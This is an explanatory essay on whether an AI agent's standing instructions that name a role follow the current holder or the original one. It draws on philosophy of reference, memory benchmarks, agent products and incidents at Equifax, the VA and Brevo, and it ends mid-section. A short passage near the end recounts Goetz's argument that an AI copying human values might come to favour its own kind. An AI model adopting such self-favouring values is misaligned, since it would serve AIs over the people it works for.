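# Whether a Standing Instruction Follows the Role or the Person Who Held It

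## What does a standing instruction point to when it names a role?

A person gives a standing instruction once, and an agent carries it out whenever its trigger occurs, for example every Friday or when a new file arrives. These instructions often mention people by role, a position that different people can hold at different times, such as team lead or treasurer. The person who holds a role at a given time is its occupant. Occupants change while the wording stays the same, so a phrase that clearly referred to one person when it was written can later fit either the original occupant or the current one.

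Suppose a manager tells an AI agent, "Forward reports to the team lead." Ana is the team lead at the time. Six months later Ben replaces her, and a week after that a report arrives.

A role-tracking agent applies the instruction to whoever holds the role when the agent acts, so it works out who leads the team now and sends the report to Ben. An occupant-tracking agent applies the instruction to the person who held the role when the manager gave it, so it sends the report to Ana, even if she now runs another department or works for a competitor. If lead(t) is the person who leads the team at time t, the role-tracking agent sends the report to lead(time of acting) and the occupant-tracking agent sends it to lead(time of instruction). Other readings exist, including one on which the instruction ends when Ana steps down. The contrast between the two agents is close to, but not identical to, the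 philosophical distinction between de dicto and de re readings of a description.

For the first six months, both expressions refer to Ana, so the two agents behave identically. The manager could check every delivery in that time, find each one correct, and still not know which kind of agent is doing the work.

An agent can end up role-tracking or occupant-tracking because of how it was built, without anyone having chosen between the two. Resolution is the step in which an agent works out which person a description refers to. An agent that resolves "the team lead" once, at set-up, and saves Ana's address is occupant-tracking, while one that resolves the phrase again for each report is role-tracking.

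### Why the question comes up with lasting instructions

"Send this report to the team lead" rarely causes trouble, because the agent usually acts before the team lead changes. If team leads change every two years on average, at random moments (an invented rate), the chance of a handover in the ten minutes between a one-off request and its execution is about one in 100,000. For a standing instruction, the chance is about 22 percent over six months and 39 percent over a year. If the instruction names a recipient, an approver and an emergency contact by role, and the holder of each role changes independently at that rate, the chance of at least one change within a year is about 78 percent.

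Single runs of an agent are still at the short end of that scale. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analyzed millions of interactions between people and agents, found that the company's programming agent, Claude Code, was working alone for longer stretches. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives a median of about 45 seconds per work step, and just over 45 minutes at the 99.9th percentile in January 2026. Runs may well have lengthened since. But an agent that writes a weekly report does so in about fifty short runs over a year, and the handover can fall between any two of them.

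The instructor (the person who gave the instruction) also becomes less involved over time. Someone who asks for a single email usually sees what happens to it, but may forget by July the wording of a recurring task they set up in January. Winston Ma, in a commentary for Bloomberg Government, *OpenClaw Raises Questions on AI Agents Acting as Trustees* (2026), contrasts earlier agents, which answered a prompt and stopped, with agents that wake on a timer and often act while the user sleeps. He likens the newer kind to a trustee, whose duty runs continuously. The comparison fits here because a trustee, too, may serve people the original instructor never met.

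### Three instructions, two answers

No single reading is always correct, so a designer can't simply build one in. Three instructions that Ana's manager might plausibly give show why.

"Forward reports to the team lead" is most naturally read as following the role. The reports are meant for whoever runs the team to act on, and after the handover that is Ben. Sending them to Ana leaves Ben uninformed and may expose the team's business to someone who no longer has a reason to see it.

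In "Send the team lead a birthday card every 3 May," the date is Ana's birthday, and "the team lead" is just a convenient way of mentioning her. An agent that followed the role would send Ben a card on the wrong day every year. The card should go to Ana if it goes to anyone, though the manager might equally want the custom to end once she leaves. The wording alone doesn't settle this. If the company sends a card to every team lead as a matter of policy, the card should go to Ben, and the date should change to his birthday.

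"Ask the team lead before spending" again follows the role, with more at stake. The manager wants permission from someone entitled to give it, and Ana's entitlement normally ended with the job. If the agent asks Ana and she absent-mindedly agrees, it spends money on the approval of someone who no longer has the authority to give it. But if the manager chose Ana because she alone had negotiated with the supplier, the instruction follows her, and Ben's approval is no substitute for hers.

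The phrase "the team lead" appears in all three cases, but the manager mentioned that person for a different reason in each. A fixed rule that doesn't account for the reason will give the wrong answer in some of them.

### Two faults that look alike

An agent that sends Ana a report that should have gone to Ben may have understood the instruction but not known that Ana had stepped down, even though the mistake looks like a misunderstanding of the instruction.

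| Agent's reading | Who the agent believes leads the team | Report goes to |
|---|---|---|
| Role-tracking | Ben | Ben |
| Role-tracking | Ana (outdated) | Ana |
| Occupant-tracking | Ben | Ana |
| Occupant-tracking | Ana (outdated) | Ana |

The agents in the second and third rows need different fixes. Telling the second-row agent about the handover corrects its error, but the third-row agent already knows about the handover and considers it irrelevant. Errors can also cancel out. A role-tracking agent that hasn't heard about the handover will correctly send the birthday card to Ana, but the same reasoning would lead it to send the next report to the wrong person.

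The evidence on the first fault comes from *Reasoning about Ambiguous Definite Descriptions* (2023), which introduced a benchmark of sentences whose descriptions can be read in two ways and found that language models at the time could not resolve them reliably. The models did worst when the description only picked out a particular individual, as in the birthday card example, and they tended to add conditions that the correct reading did not require. The result is three years old, so it is weak evidence about current models.

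Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied the second fault more recently in *STALE*, which tests whether models detect that a remembered fact about a user is no longer true when nobody announces the change. In one example, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. The workplace equivalent would be a message in which Ben thanks everyone for coming to his first planning meeting. The benchmark tests each of its 400 scenarios with a direct question about whether the old fact still holds, a request that wrongly assumes it does, and an ordinary request whose proper handling depends on the new fact.

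The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 55.2 percent overall. On the simpler scenarios, where the old and new remarks concern the same fact, it recognised the change in 92 percent of cases when asked directly, but rejected a false presupposition in only 30 percent. The low rejection rate is worrying for standing instructions because their wording can contain the same kind of presupposition. An instruction such as "Send the weekly report to Ana, who leads the team" repeats the claim that Ana is the leader each time it runs, even after someone else has taken over.

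The third kind of request is the closest match to forwarding a report, because the agent has to act without being asked who leads the team. On these requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 71 percent in the simpler scenarios and 55 percent in those where a change in one fact undermines another. Qwen3.5-27B recognised the simpler changes 76 percent of the time but acted on them 39 percent of the time. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) found a similar gap in agents that use tools. In 55 test episodes the system retrieved the correct, latest value, and the agent acted on it in 30 of those.

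These results suggest that asking the agent who leads the team is not a reliable way to tell the two faults apart. An agent that answers "Ben" and still writes to Ana may be occupant-tracking, or it may read the instruction in the usual way and fail to use a fact it holds. The scenarios in *STALE* come from users' everyday lives, not from organisations, and newer models have appeared since, so the scores are better evidence that this second fault exists than of how common it is today.

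The second fault, at least, can be reduced without changing the model. Chao and colleagues built a memory system that decides which older memories each new piece of information overturns. With the same underlying model, GPT-4o-mini, the overall score rose from 8.7 to 68.0 percent. Scores on the ordinary requests also rose, but only to 32 percent on the simpler scenarios and 43 percent on the others, which is still poor for an agent that has to forward reports unprompted.

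### Standing orders in current products

Until recently, most of this would have mattered mainly to people who write office procedures. It became a practical question for AI agents in early 2026. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) reports that assistants that keep their memory and tools from one session to the next came into mainstream use at that time. The best known is OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects such assistants to messaging apps.

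In OpenClaw's user guide *Standing orders*, a standing order gives the agent "permanent operating authority" over a defined program of work. For each program, the user writes down its scope (what the agent may do), triggers (when it acts), approval gates (what needs human approval first) and escalation rules (when to stop and ask for help). The agent loads this text at the start of every session. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), which reports on experiments with OpenClaw agents, notes that people set up recurring behaviour in natural language instead of code. The model therefore receives a phrase like "the team lead" as text and has to interpret it at each run. Scheduled tasks in those experiments also often failed to start, so a report that never reaches Ben doesn't necessarily mean that the agent misread the instruction.

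OpenClaw's templates refer to people almost entirely by role. A status report goes to "stakeholders" every Friday at 4 pm. A finance program needs the owner's approval for recommendations and sends an immediate alert about any single item above $500. When one person runs an agent on a private machine, "owner" is unlikely to cause trouble. In a company, "owner" can be a job that changes hands, which makes two of the examples awkward.

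One example is a daily inbox summary. The task text is an instruction to report to the owner, but the delivery setting in the same command is a fixed phone number. If the number is Ana's and Ben becomes the owner, the summary will still go to Ana's phone, even if the agent correctly interprets "the owner" as Ben.

The other is a social media program in which the owner reviews every post for the first 30 days, after which the agent has standing approval. Suppose Ben takes over from Ana on day 40. Posts continue to go out because Ana reviewed the first month's, and the template has no rule on whether Ben gets his own 30-day review period. OpenClaw advises users to update standing orders as their needs change and to review the agent's logs weekly. But the guide has no provision for a change of recipient or approver, and a log entry that records a report sent to "the team lead" looks like compliance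 no matter who received it.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT's workspace agents in April 2026 for companies and schools. They are built for colleagues to share, so changes of personnel are routine. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) gives the example of an agent that pulls data every Friday and shares a report with the team, and promises that agents keep working "even when you're away". OpenAI explicitly chose role-tracking for access to the agent itself. Under OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*, an owner can share an agent with a group, and new members then gain access while people who leave lose the access the group gave them, without anyone editing the agent.

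The same help page describes nothing equivalent for people whom the agent's instructions mention. If those instructions tell it to send the Friday report to the team lead, the software that keeps the group's membership current does not determine whether the report goes to Ana or Ben. The available safeguards help only partly. A builder can restrict emails to a particular domain, but Ana and Ben share one while both work at the company. By default, actions that send or change something need a person's approval, as OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) also stresses, and an attentive person might spot the wrong name. But builders can switch that approval off, and would clearly be tempted to for a routine weekly email.

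Simpler scheduling tools leave the same gap. Anthropic's *Schedule recurring tasks in Claude Cowork* describes how Claude saves the user's prompt and reruns it at a chosen interval; the user can edit, pause or delete the task. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* describes tasks that pause when an action needs approval and wait for the user to review it. The approver there is clear because it is the person whose account runs the task. "Ask the team lead before spending" refers to someone else, identified only by role, and neither company's page has a rule for whether to ask Ana or Ben.

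## What are the possible readings, and how do philosophers and linguists tell them apart?

Philosophers distinguish two readings of a sentence such as "Omar wants to interview the mayor." Suppose Omar is a journalist writing about how the city is run. He wants to interview whoever is mayor, so if an election next week brings in someone new, he will interview the new mayor. This is the de dicto reading (Latin for "about what is said"), on which the description "the mayor" is part of what he wants. Suppose instead that he is writing a biography of the current mayor, Lena, who is an old school friend. He will then want to interview her even if she loses the election. This is the de re reading ("about the thing"), on which "the mayor" only picks out a particular person.

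Logicians describe the difference as one of scope, meaning which parts of a sentence fall inside the want and which fall outside it. On the de dicto reading, Omar wants it to be true that someone is the mayor and he interviews that person. On the de re reading, someone is the mayor, and Omar wants to interview that person. Being mayor falls outside the want on this second reading, so Omar needn't know that the person is mayor. A colleague could correctly say "Omar wants to interview the mayor" even if Omar last saw Lena at school and doesn't know what she does for a living.

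### Four readings of a lasting instruction

Omar's wish ends after one interview, but "Forward reports to the team lead" applies to every report until someone cancels it. If the manager gives the instruction at time t0 and a report arrives at time t, a role-tracking agent sends the report to lead(t), the person leading the team at t, while an occupant-tracking agent sends it to lead(t0), the person who was leading the team at t0.

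Some instructions fit neither the role reading nor the person reading. A manager might write "Send the team lead my travel plans every month" because the manager trusts Ana with private information and thinks she needs it for her job. After Ben takes over as team lead, Ana no longer needs the plans, and the manager hasn't decided whether to trust Ben with them. The instruction then has a lapsing reading, in which it covers Ana while she leads the team and then ends. A different manager might write "Copy the team lead on every letter to the supplier" because Ana negotiated the contract and whoever leads the team has to carry it out. After that handover, both Ana and Ben should get copies.

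| Reading | Who gets a report that arrives at time t | After Ben's appointment | If Carla later succeeds Ben | If Ana later returns to the role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-tracking | lead(t) | Ben | Carla | Ana |
| Occupant-tracking | lead(t0) | Ana | Ana | Ana |
| Lapsing | lead(t0), if that person has led without a break since t0; otherwise nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Both people | lead(t0) and lead(t) | Ana and Ben | Ana and Carla | Ana |

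In the last column, a lapsed instruction stays lapsed when Ana comes back. A manager who wants it only suspended while she is away would have to say so. The "both people" reading becomes ambiguous once Carla arrives. The manager could have meant the original and current leads, as in the table, or everyone who has held the role since the start, which would still include Ben.

Sending everything to both Ana and Ben is risky under either reading. If the manager meant the role, Ana receives team business that no longer concerns her, and if the manager meant Ana, Ben learns something meant for her alone. An agent seeking approval would also have to know whether it needs a yes from both of them or from either.

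### Why de dicto does not mean role-tracking

A de dicto instruction can call for an occupant-tracking agent, even though in Omar's case the de dicto reading leads to the new mayor and the de re reading to the old one. Suppose the manager says, "Pass every message about the Harris complaint to the team lead, so that the customer deals with one person throughout." The manager has no special interest in Ana, who is team lead then. Had Ben been leading the team that day, the messages would have gone to him, so the description is part of what the manager wants and the instruction is de dicto. But when Ben takes over halfway through, an agent should keep sending the messages to Ana, because the manager wanted continuity.

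This is possible because a description can fall inside or outside two parts of a standing instruction, the manager's want and the repetition ("every time a message arrives"). The description therefore has three possible positions.

- Someone leads the team at t0, and the manager wants that person to get the message every time. This is de re and occupant-tracking, like the birthday card.
- The manager wants there to be one person, whoever leads the team at t0, who gets the message every time. This is de dicto and occupant-tracking, like the complaint.
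- The manager wants it to be the case, every time, that whoever leads the team then gets the message. This is de dicto and role-tracking, like the reports.

Two questions distinguish the three cases. The first is who the manager would have wanted the instruction to apply to if Ben had already been the team lead in January, and it separates de dicto from de re readings. The second is who the manager wants it to apply to once Ben takes over in July, and it separates role-tracking from occupant-tracking. For the reports, the answer to both questions is Ben. For the card on 3 May, the answer to both is Ana, since the date is her birthday whoever leads the team. For the complaint, the answer to the first is Ben and the answer to the second is Ana.

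### Whom the instructor had in mind

The philosopher Keith Donnellan (1966) distinguished two uses of a description in *Reference and Definite Descriptions*. A speaker who uses a description attributively says something about whoever fits it. A speaker who uses it referentially wants the audience to recognise a particular person, and could use a name instead. Donnellan's example is "Smith's murderer is insane." Someone who finds Smith's body and sees how brutally he died, but has no idea who did it, uses the description attributively. Someone who says the same sentence about Jones's odd behaviour at his trial for the murder uses it referentially. If it turns out that Smith killed himself, the first speaker has called nobody insane, but the second has still called Jones insane.

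Donnellan applies the same test to orders, which makes his paper more useful here than most of the literature that followed. Suppose someone says "Bring me the book on the table" when the only book around is beside the table. If the speaker had that book in mind, a helper can fetch it, ask whether it is the one the speaker meant, and so obey the order. But suppose the speaker has just heard that somebody has put a book on a prized antique table, where nothing should go. Then a book that was never on the table can't be the right one, and if there is no book on the table, nobody can obey the order.

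The same goes for the team lead. Suppose Ana's title was really "coordinator" and the team has never had a lead. If the manager used "the team lead" referentially, an agent can still deliver the reports to Ana and confirm that she is the person the manager meant. If the manager used it attributively, the agent has nobody to deliver them to.

That confirming question works well for a book, which someone fetches once, but it can mislead when the instruction is a standing one. In July the agent asks, "When you said the team lead, did you mean Ana?" The manager remembers typing the instruction in January with Ana sitting at the next desk and truthfully says yes, even though the reports should go to Ben.

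Donnellan explains why having someone in mind doesn't settle the matter. He varies the murder case so that the speaker, like everyone else, believes Jones is guilty, and says that Smith's murderer is insane because anyone who killed so horribly would have to be. If the real killer turns out to be someone else who is insane, the speaker can claim to have been right. The use was attributive, even though the speaker could have named a culprit. In the same way, a manager can know that Ana leads the team, picture her reading the reports, and still want them to go to whoever runs the team.

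Donnellan thinks a description is very likely being used referentially if the speaker and audience would pick out the same individual, though he calls this a presumption, not an entailment. For standing instructions, even the presumption seems too strong, because managers usually know who leads their teams, yet much of what they send a team lead is meant for whoever holds the job.

Another of Donnellan's examples shows how the January instruction can cover Ben without the manager having referred to him, or even heard of him. In 1960, someone might have predicted that the Republican candidate for president in 1964 would be a conservative. The candidate turned out to be Barry Goldwater, but Donnellan finds it odd to say that the speaker had been talking about him. The prediction was about whoever would be the candidate.

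Referential use also differs from occupant-tracking, because it depends on whom the speaker meant rather than on who held the role when the instruction was given. Suppose the manager gives the instruction in August with Ana in mind, unaware that Ben took over in July. Then lead(t0) is Ben, so a role-tracking agent and an occupant-tracking agent would both write to Ben, even though the manager meant Ana.

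Donnellan doesn't think an agent could tell from the sentence which of the two uses is intended. The grammar and the meanings of the words seem to him to be the same in both. He suggests calling such sentences "pragmatically ambiguous", because the role of the description depends on the speaker's intentions. He admits that he has no argument for this, only intuitions.

### What the words refer to and what the speaker refers to

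Saul Kripke replied to Donnellan in *Speaker's Reference and Semantic Reference* (1977). He begins with a distinction that applies throughout language, between what words mean and what a speaker means by them. The lecture notes *Kripke on Donnellan* describe one of his examples, in which someone who says that the cops are around the corner may well mean that it's time to leave, though the words mean only that the police are nearby.

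Kripke draws the same distinction for reference. The semantic referent of an expression is whatever it designates in the speaker's language, and the speaker's referent is the thing the speaker wants to talk about and believes the expression designates. In his best-known case, two people see Smith in the distance and mistake him for Jones. "What is Jones doing?" asks one. "Raking the leaves," says the other. They are talking about Smith, but the name "Jones" still refers to Jones, and nobody would conclude that the name has two meanings. Donnellan's referential uses could be slips of the same kind. Kripke describes his conclusions as methodological. He argues that such cases can't show by themselves that descriptions have two meanings, because the slips would occur even in a language where, by stipulation, a description always stood for whatever fits it.

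One example is the manager who gives the instruction in August while thinking of Ana. The semantic referent of "the team lead" is Ben, but the speaker's referent is Ana. A human assistant would probably say, "You know Ben leads the team now?" and the manager would probably welcome the correction.

The ordinary handover is different, because nobody makes a mistake. In January the manager and the words both refer to Ana. After Ben's appointment, Ana is still the person the manager was talking about, but Ben now fits the description. Kripke explains the two kinds of reference by two kinds of intention: a general one, to use the expression for whatever it designates, and a specific one, to talk about a certain person on this occasion. In January the manager can have both without noticing that there are two. Kripke's account doesn't settle which intention should govern a delivery in July. That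 depends on which one the manager would keep after learning that they now point to different people, and the purpose of the instruction is usually the best clue.

An instruction that names Ana instead of "the team lead" may still be meant for whoever holds the role. The name refers to Ana, but a manager may use it only because she leads the team, and may want Ben to get the reports once he takes over.

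Kripke also warns against identifying Donnellan's distinction with de dicto and de re. "Smith's murderer is insane" can be used in either of Donnellan's ways, though it contains no word such as "wants" or "believes" whose scope the description could fall inside or outside. A speaker can also say of Smith's murderer, whoever that may be, that the police know he did it but aren't telling. The speaker is using the description attributively, but the report is de re because it is about knowledge the police have of a particular man.

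He adds that no two-way distinction can replace scope. His example, from a time when astronomers counted nine planets, is "The number of planets might have been necessarily even." If the description is read outside both "might" and "necessarily," the sentence means that nine might have been necessarily even, which is false. If it is read inside both, the sentence means that it might have been necessary for there to be an even number of planets, which is also false. If it is read between them, the sentence is true, because there might have been eight planets, and eight is necessarily even. The description in the Harris complaint is also in a middle position, inside the want and outside the repetition, so calling the complaint de dicto doesn't tell an agent where to send the messages.

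### Roles, values and points of view

The linguist Gilles Fauconnier, in *Mental Spaces*, treats the distinction between de dicto and de re as one case of a more general phenomenon. A mental space is a partial picture of a situation that people build as they think and talk, such as what someone believes, what happens in a film or how things stood last year. Links connect the people and things in one space to their counterparts in another. Under his Access Principle, a speaker can identify *b* by naming or describing *a* if *b* is the counterpart of *a*.

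Fauconnier illustrates this with an example in which someone introduces James Bond to Ursula as Earl Grey, a wealthy tea importer, and she finds him handsome. A speaker can report that Ursula thinks the wealthy tea importer is handsome, which describes him according to her beliefs, or that she thinks the top British spy is handsome, which describes him according to the speaker's beliefs. Both report the same belief of Ursula's, although she might not agree with the second wording.

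Fauconnier holds that the same ambiguities arise between any two spaces, including two times, so his theory is easy to apply to the handover. In the January space, "the team lead" describes Ana, and her counterpart in the July space is Ana again, now in another department. An agent that identifies the team lead in January and then finds her July counterpart will pick Ana, while an agent that looks in the July space for someone who fits the description will pick Ben. The words allow both readings. This fits the textbook account in *Meaning construction* (Evans and Green, 2006), which describes sentences as only "partial instructions" for building these spaces.

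He also argues that a sentence has no fixed number of readings. "If I were your father, I would help you" has at least three, and by his count it has nine if Kirk Douglas says it to Jane Fonda while they are making a film. So there may be more readings than the four in the table. The team lead may differ between the manager's beliefs, the staff directory and the facts, and between January and July, so one phrase has up to six candidates. In practice most of them will be the same person, and the manager is unlikely to want whoever the directory wrongly listed in January. But an agent that relies on the directory may follow a reading that nobody intended.

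Fauconnier also distinguishes roles from values, which is closer to the subject of standing instructions. His example is "The president changes every seven years," written when French presidents served seven-year terms. On the role reading, a different person takes office every seven years. On the value reading, one person changes in some way every seven years, perhaps in opinion or appearance. The role is a function from times to people, like lead, and a value is the person it gives at a particular time, like lead(t0). The ambiguity can't depend on anyone's wants or beliefs, since the sentence isn't about them, or on whether the speaker has a particular president in mind, since that makes no difference here.

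The fit between Fauconnier's sentence and role-tracking is close but imperfect. In "The president changes every seven years," the office's holder changes, and no individual need change at all. A role-tracking agent needs a person to email, so it has to use the function to find one each time a report arrives. The nearest workplace parallel to Fauconnier's sentence would be "Tell me when the team lead changes," where the manager wants to hear about a new appointment, not a change in Ana herself.

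The distinction between roles and values also applies to handover announcements, since "Ben is the team lead" gives a role its new value. Fauconnier's *Roles and Values* (1991) relates the two notions to peculiarities in the grammar of French sentences of this form. An agent that reads the announcement only as a fact about Ben, without connecting it to the phrase in its instructions, will miss that the phrase may now refer to him.

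### A noun with its own time

"Most lawyers had an unhappy childhood" makes sense because "lawyers" can refer to people who are lawyers now, even though they weren't lawyers as children. The example appears in *A semantics for temporally dependent referring expressions*, a set of slides on how nouns relate to time. The linguist Mürvet Enç had argued in the 1980s that such cases were a problem for theories of tense. *Towards a referential analysis of temporal expressions* (Enç 1986) followed a dissertation whose title describes nouns as indexicals, which are words such as "now" and "here" that depend on context for what they refer to.

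Enç opposed theories on which tense applies to a whole sentence and a noun falls either inside or outside its scope. On those theories, a noun can describe people only as they are at the time the verb is about or at the time of speaking. Neither time works for "The fugitives are now in jail", because the people stopped being fugitives once they were in jail, and the sentence has no past tense that could make the noun refer to an earlier time. On Enç's view, as *A semantics for temporally dependent referring expressions* summarises it, every noun or verb that describes something has its own time, with no restriction on how those times relate.

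If context supplies the time, a computer program needs some way to track context. In computational linguistics, Hinrichs (1988) used a contextual analysis of nouns in *Tense, Quantifiers, and Contexts* to handle the cases Enç had raised. He argued that this analysis added no extra complexity to his treatment of expressions that depend on time.

This work explains why the verb in an instruction gives so little guidance. "Forward" determines when the agent acts, but not the time at which someone has to be the team lead. That time can be t0, t, or another time. Suppose a report arrives a week after the handover and covers the previous month, when Ana was still in charge. If the manager wants the team lead to confirm the figures, the report should go to whoever led the team during that month. If p is the period a report covers, the recipient is lead(p). The first report after the handover therefore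 goes to Ana, and later ones go to Ben.

This reading isn't in the table, and someone who checked only that first report would mistake the agent for one that tracks the occupant. It is also common in offices, where a June timesheet normally needs the signature of whoever supervised the work that month.

On the lapsing reading, Ana has to fit the description from when the manager gives the instruction until the agent acts. Enç's analysis allows each noun its own time but doesn't by itself require the description to fit throughout a period. That requirement has to come from the reason for the instruction or from explicit wording, such as "Send Ana my travel plans while she leads the team."

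### What writers on AI have made of the distinction

*Donnellan's Distinction As An Adequacy Test For A Referring Model* (Kronfeld, 1988) is an early application of the distinction in AI research. It analyses the cognitive structures that underlie the referential and attributive uses, as a first step towards a model of how speakers refer to things in conversation. Even a program that handled reference well would still need instructions about who should receive next year's reports.

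More recent writers have applied the de dicto/de re distinction to an AI system's goals. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed that an AI is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants it to do, and specified that he meant this de dicto. Suppose the AI goes to buy apples because it believes its user likes them, when the user prefers oranges. The AI is still aligned by Christiano's definition, because it is trying to do what the user wants and is only mistaken about what that is.

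By that standard, an agent that sends Ben's reports to Ana may be perfectly aligned. Its directory may be outdated, or it may wrongly believe that the manager wanted Ana to have the reports personally. The definition isn't meant to separate those faults, and it doesn't favour role-tracking. If the manager's wish was about Ana, an agent that wants, de dicto, to do whatever the manager wants will send her a birthday card. "De dicto" here describes how the agent relates to the manager's wishes, which can themselves be de dicto or de re about the team lead.

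Christiano's account of asking questions is more directly useful. He writes that an aligned AI should decide whether to check a preference by weighing how much the matter means to the user, how confident the AI already is and how annoying the question would be. For an agent that has just learned of Ben's appointment, one question about the weekly reports would be less trouble than months of misdirected reports. The agent should ask what the manager wants from now on, because the manager could truthfully answer "Did you mean Ana?" without settling who should get the reports now.

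Phil Goetz, in a discussion of a fable about AI, argues that human values contain references that have to be resolved before anyone can copy them into a machine. If people care about "us", an AI that learns from them could end up caring about human beings in particular, about anything that meets whatever standard humans meet, or about its own kind. The last comes from a de se reading ("about oneself"), in which "us" means whichever group the thinker belongs to. Goetz considers this the most likely reading of human values and therefore a danger, since an AI that copied such a value faithfully would look after AIs.

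One objection is that a system which learns by watching people wouldn't normally make this substitution. If it sees someone reach for a cookie, it learns that this person should get the cookie, and making it want one for itself would take extra work. Goetz replied that real goals come with conditions and conflicts, so a system has to understand why the person wants the cookie before it can act sensibly. That is a reasonable argument that a system needs to know people's reasons, but it gives less support to his prediction about what an AI would end up valuing. He offers no experiment for that prediction, and the question of forwarding reports doesn't depend on it.

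The narrower claim about copying does carry over. Suppose Ana writes "Copy me on every report" and Ben inherits her account, including the saved instruction. The text hasn't changed, but an agent that works out "me" from the account's current user will now copy Ben. That may be right, if Ana wanted the reports because she led the team, or wrong, if she was collecting them for a project she took with her. Similarly, when another department copies the instruction "Ask the team lead before spending", the phrase "the team lead" starts to refer to a different team's leader, which is presumably what that department wants. An agent that stores only the wording can't recover the original reference, because it needs t0 to work out lead(t0) and needs to know who wrote the sentence to work out who "me" was.

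## What has gone wrong when the wrong reading was followed?

After a handover, a message can go astray because someone misread the instruction or because the record of who holds the role is out of date. It can also go astray when everyone knows that Ana has left but nobody has the job of deciding who should get her reports now. Clearer wording and an up-to-date directory won't solve this last problem on their own.

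In the documented cases below where messages failed to reach the right new person, the failures came from outdated records and missing owners. Nobody seems to have believed the messages were meant for someone else. Wrong readings are easier to find in the opposite case, where an arrangement passed to the new occupant but some of the people who had set it up wanted the previous one.

### A security warning at Equifax

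Equifax, a US company that compiles consumers' credit histories, lost data on at least 145.5 million people in 2017. On 8 March that year, the US government's computer emergency team had publicised a flaw in Apache Struts, software that Equifax used on a website where consumers could dispute errors in their credit reports. Equifax officials told the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, that the company had circulated the warning among its systems administrators, but the recipient list was out of date, so the warning did not reach the people who should have installed the patch (GAO, *Data Protection*, 2018).

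Intruders found the unpatched website on 10 March but took no data then. Attackers began extracting data on 13 May, 66 days after the public warning, and continued for about 76 days before Equifax noticed. They got into 48 other databases from the website's three. Equifax later identified another 2.4 million people whose names and partial driver's licence details the attackers had taken.

The recipient list was not the only cause. A scan that Equifax ran a week after the warning also missed the flaw. The attackers found unencrypted passwords that gave them access to more databases, and an expired digital certificate had stopped the company's monitoring equipment from inspecting encrypted traffic. But the passwords and the certificate mattered only once the attackers were inside, and a patch installed before 13 May would probably have closed the route they used. GAO took the explanation from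 Equifax officials and did not independently test the company's security.

Equifax wanted to reach whoever maintained the affected software, but its email list was out of date and didn't include them. A list that nobody updates has the same effect as an agent that follows the person who held a role instead of the role itself. However, calling the list "out of date" implies that someone should have kept it current, so the fault lay in how Equifax maintained the list, not in how it understood the instruction.

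GAO doesn't explain how the list became outdated. The list may have included people who had left or omitted people who had joined. Or responsibility for the website may have passed from one person to another while both still worked there. This would be the easiest to overlook, because the first person's address would still work and a warning sent there would appear to have arrived.

### Test results for clinicians who had left

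The medical records software at US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals and clinics sends a "view alert" to the clinician who ordered a test when the result comes in. VA policy requires cover for clinicians who are away, such as a colleague who handles their alerts as a surrogate.

The VA Office of Inspector General's *View Alert Process Failures and the Impact on Patient Care* (2021) reports that when clinicians in central Alabama left without a surrogate, their alerts went to the employees who supported the records software, according to staff. One of these coordinators assigned the alerts to other clinicians, but the interim chief of staff stopped this because clinicians found it overwhelming to receive a colleague's alerts as well as their own. The coordinators then sent department managers lists of the alerts, asked them to name someone to receive them, and redirected the alerts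 to the managers in the meantime. According to one coordinator, the interim chief of staff stopped that too, without giving a reason.

The coordinators knew that the clinicians had left, and nobody argued that a departed doctor should keep receiving test results, but no one had the job of choosing a new recipient. A regional official confirmed that the Alabama hospitals had no requirements for designating surrogates and had not set out what surrogates should do. All six executives the inspectors listed at the time of their December 2019 visit were interim or acting, which probably made the matter harder to settle.

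The inspectors reviewed 1,218 unaddressed alerts from July to December 2019 that belonged to departed clinicians without surrogates. Of these, 284 concerned abnormal results, discontinued referrals to outside clinics or suicidal behaviour. Ten patients' cases needed further review, six of them from a single clinician. The problems included diabetes management, thyroid imaging and urology care. The inspectors counted these ten among 33 patients whose clinical problems the hospitals had not managed adequately by February 2020.

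Someone may have dealt with a result even if an alert about it was left unaddressed, since the software may show the same alert to several clinicians and any of them can find the result in the patient's record. The departed clinicians' alerts were also a small part of a backlog that the hospitals put at about 47,000 in November 2019. The report describes two cases in which clinicians were slow to follow up a patient's cancer, but doesn't link either case to a clinician who had left.

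Sending alerts to whoever held the role would not have solved the problem on its own. In 2017 clinicians there received an average of 85 alerts a day, so one covering for a departed colleague might have had to read about 170. An agent that correctly identifies Ben as Ana's successor can still send him more than he can handle.

The VA Office of Inspector General was still concerned about alerts this year. Its *Review of Primary Care Providers’ Completion of Electronic Health Record Documentation* (2026) examined whether leaders in Augusta, Georgia, checked that clinicians processed them.

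### A renewal notice to a disabled address

Organisations register their domain names through companies called registrars, which send a notice to a contact address when a name is about to expire. In the summer of 2023 the email marketing company Brevo disabled the address that received these notices for brevo.com. Brevo admits in its account of the resulting outage that it hadn't realised the address was important.

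Two other safeguards failed. Brevo had switched on automatic renewal, but the payment method expired before the renewal date. Brevo also used an outside service to monitor its domains, but this one wasn't on the service's list because the registrar was new. The domain expired on 11 September.

It makes little difference whether the address had belonged to a former employee or was a shared mailbox. The registrar was using the contact details Brevo had given it, and the people who disabled the address didn't know what depended on it. The main problem was therefore that nobody was responsible for the instruction. The registrar's record went out of date when the address stopped working, but someone at Brevo would have had to know that it mattered to correct it.

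Missed renewals seem to be common. *Why it's important to keep your registrant data up to date*, by Australia's domain name administrator, auDA, describes frequent panicked calls from businesses whose websites and email have stopped working. Often, the renewal notices went astray because the contact details were out of date. At best, the business registers the name again and service returns within a few days, but someone else may register it first.

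### Followers of the president's accounts

Followers of the US president's official social media accounts have had the opposite problem. Following an account is a standing instruction to show its new posts. The follower both gives the instruction and receives the posts, while the sender holds the role. Someone who followed @POTUS ("president of the United States") on Twitter in 2016 may have wanted to hear from Barack Obama or from whoever was president, and clicking "follow" doesn't show which.

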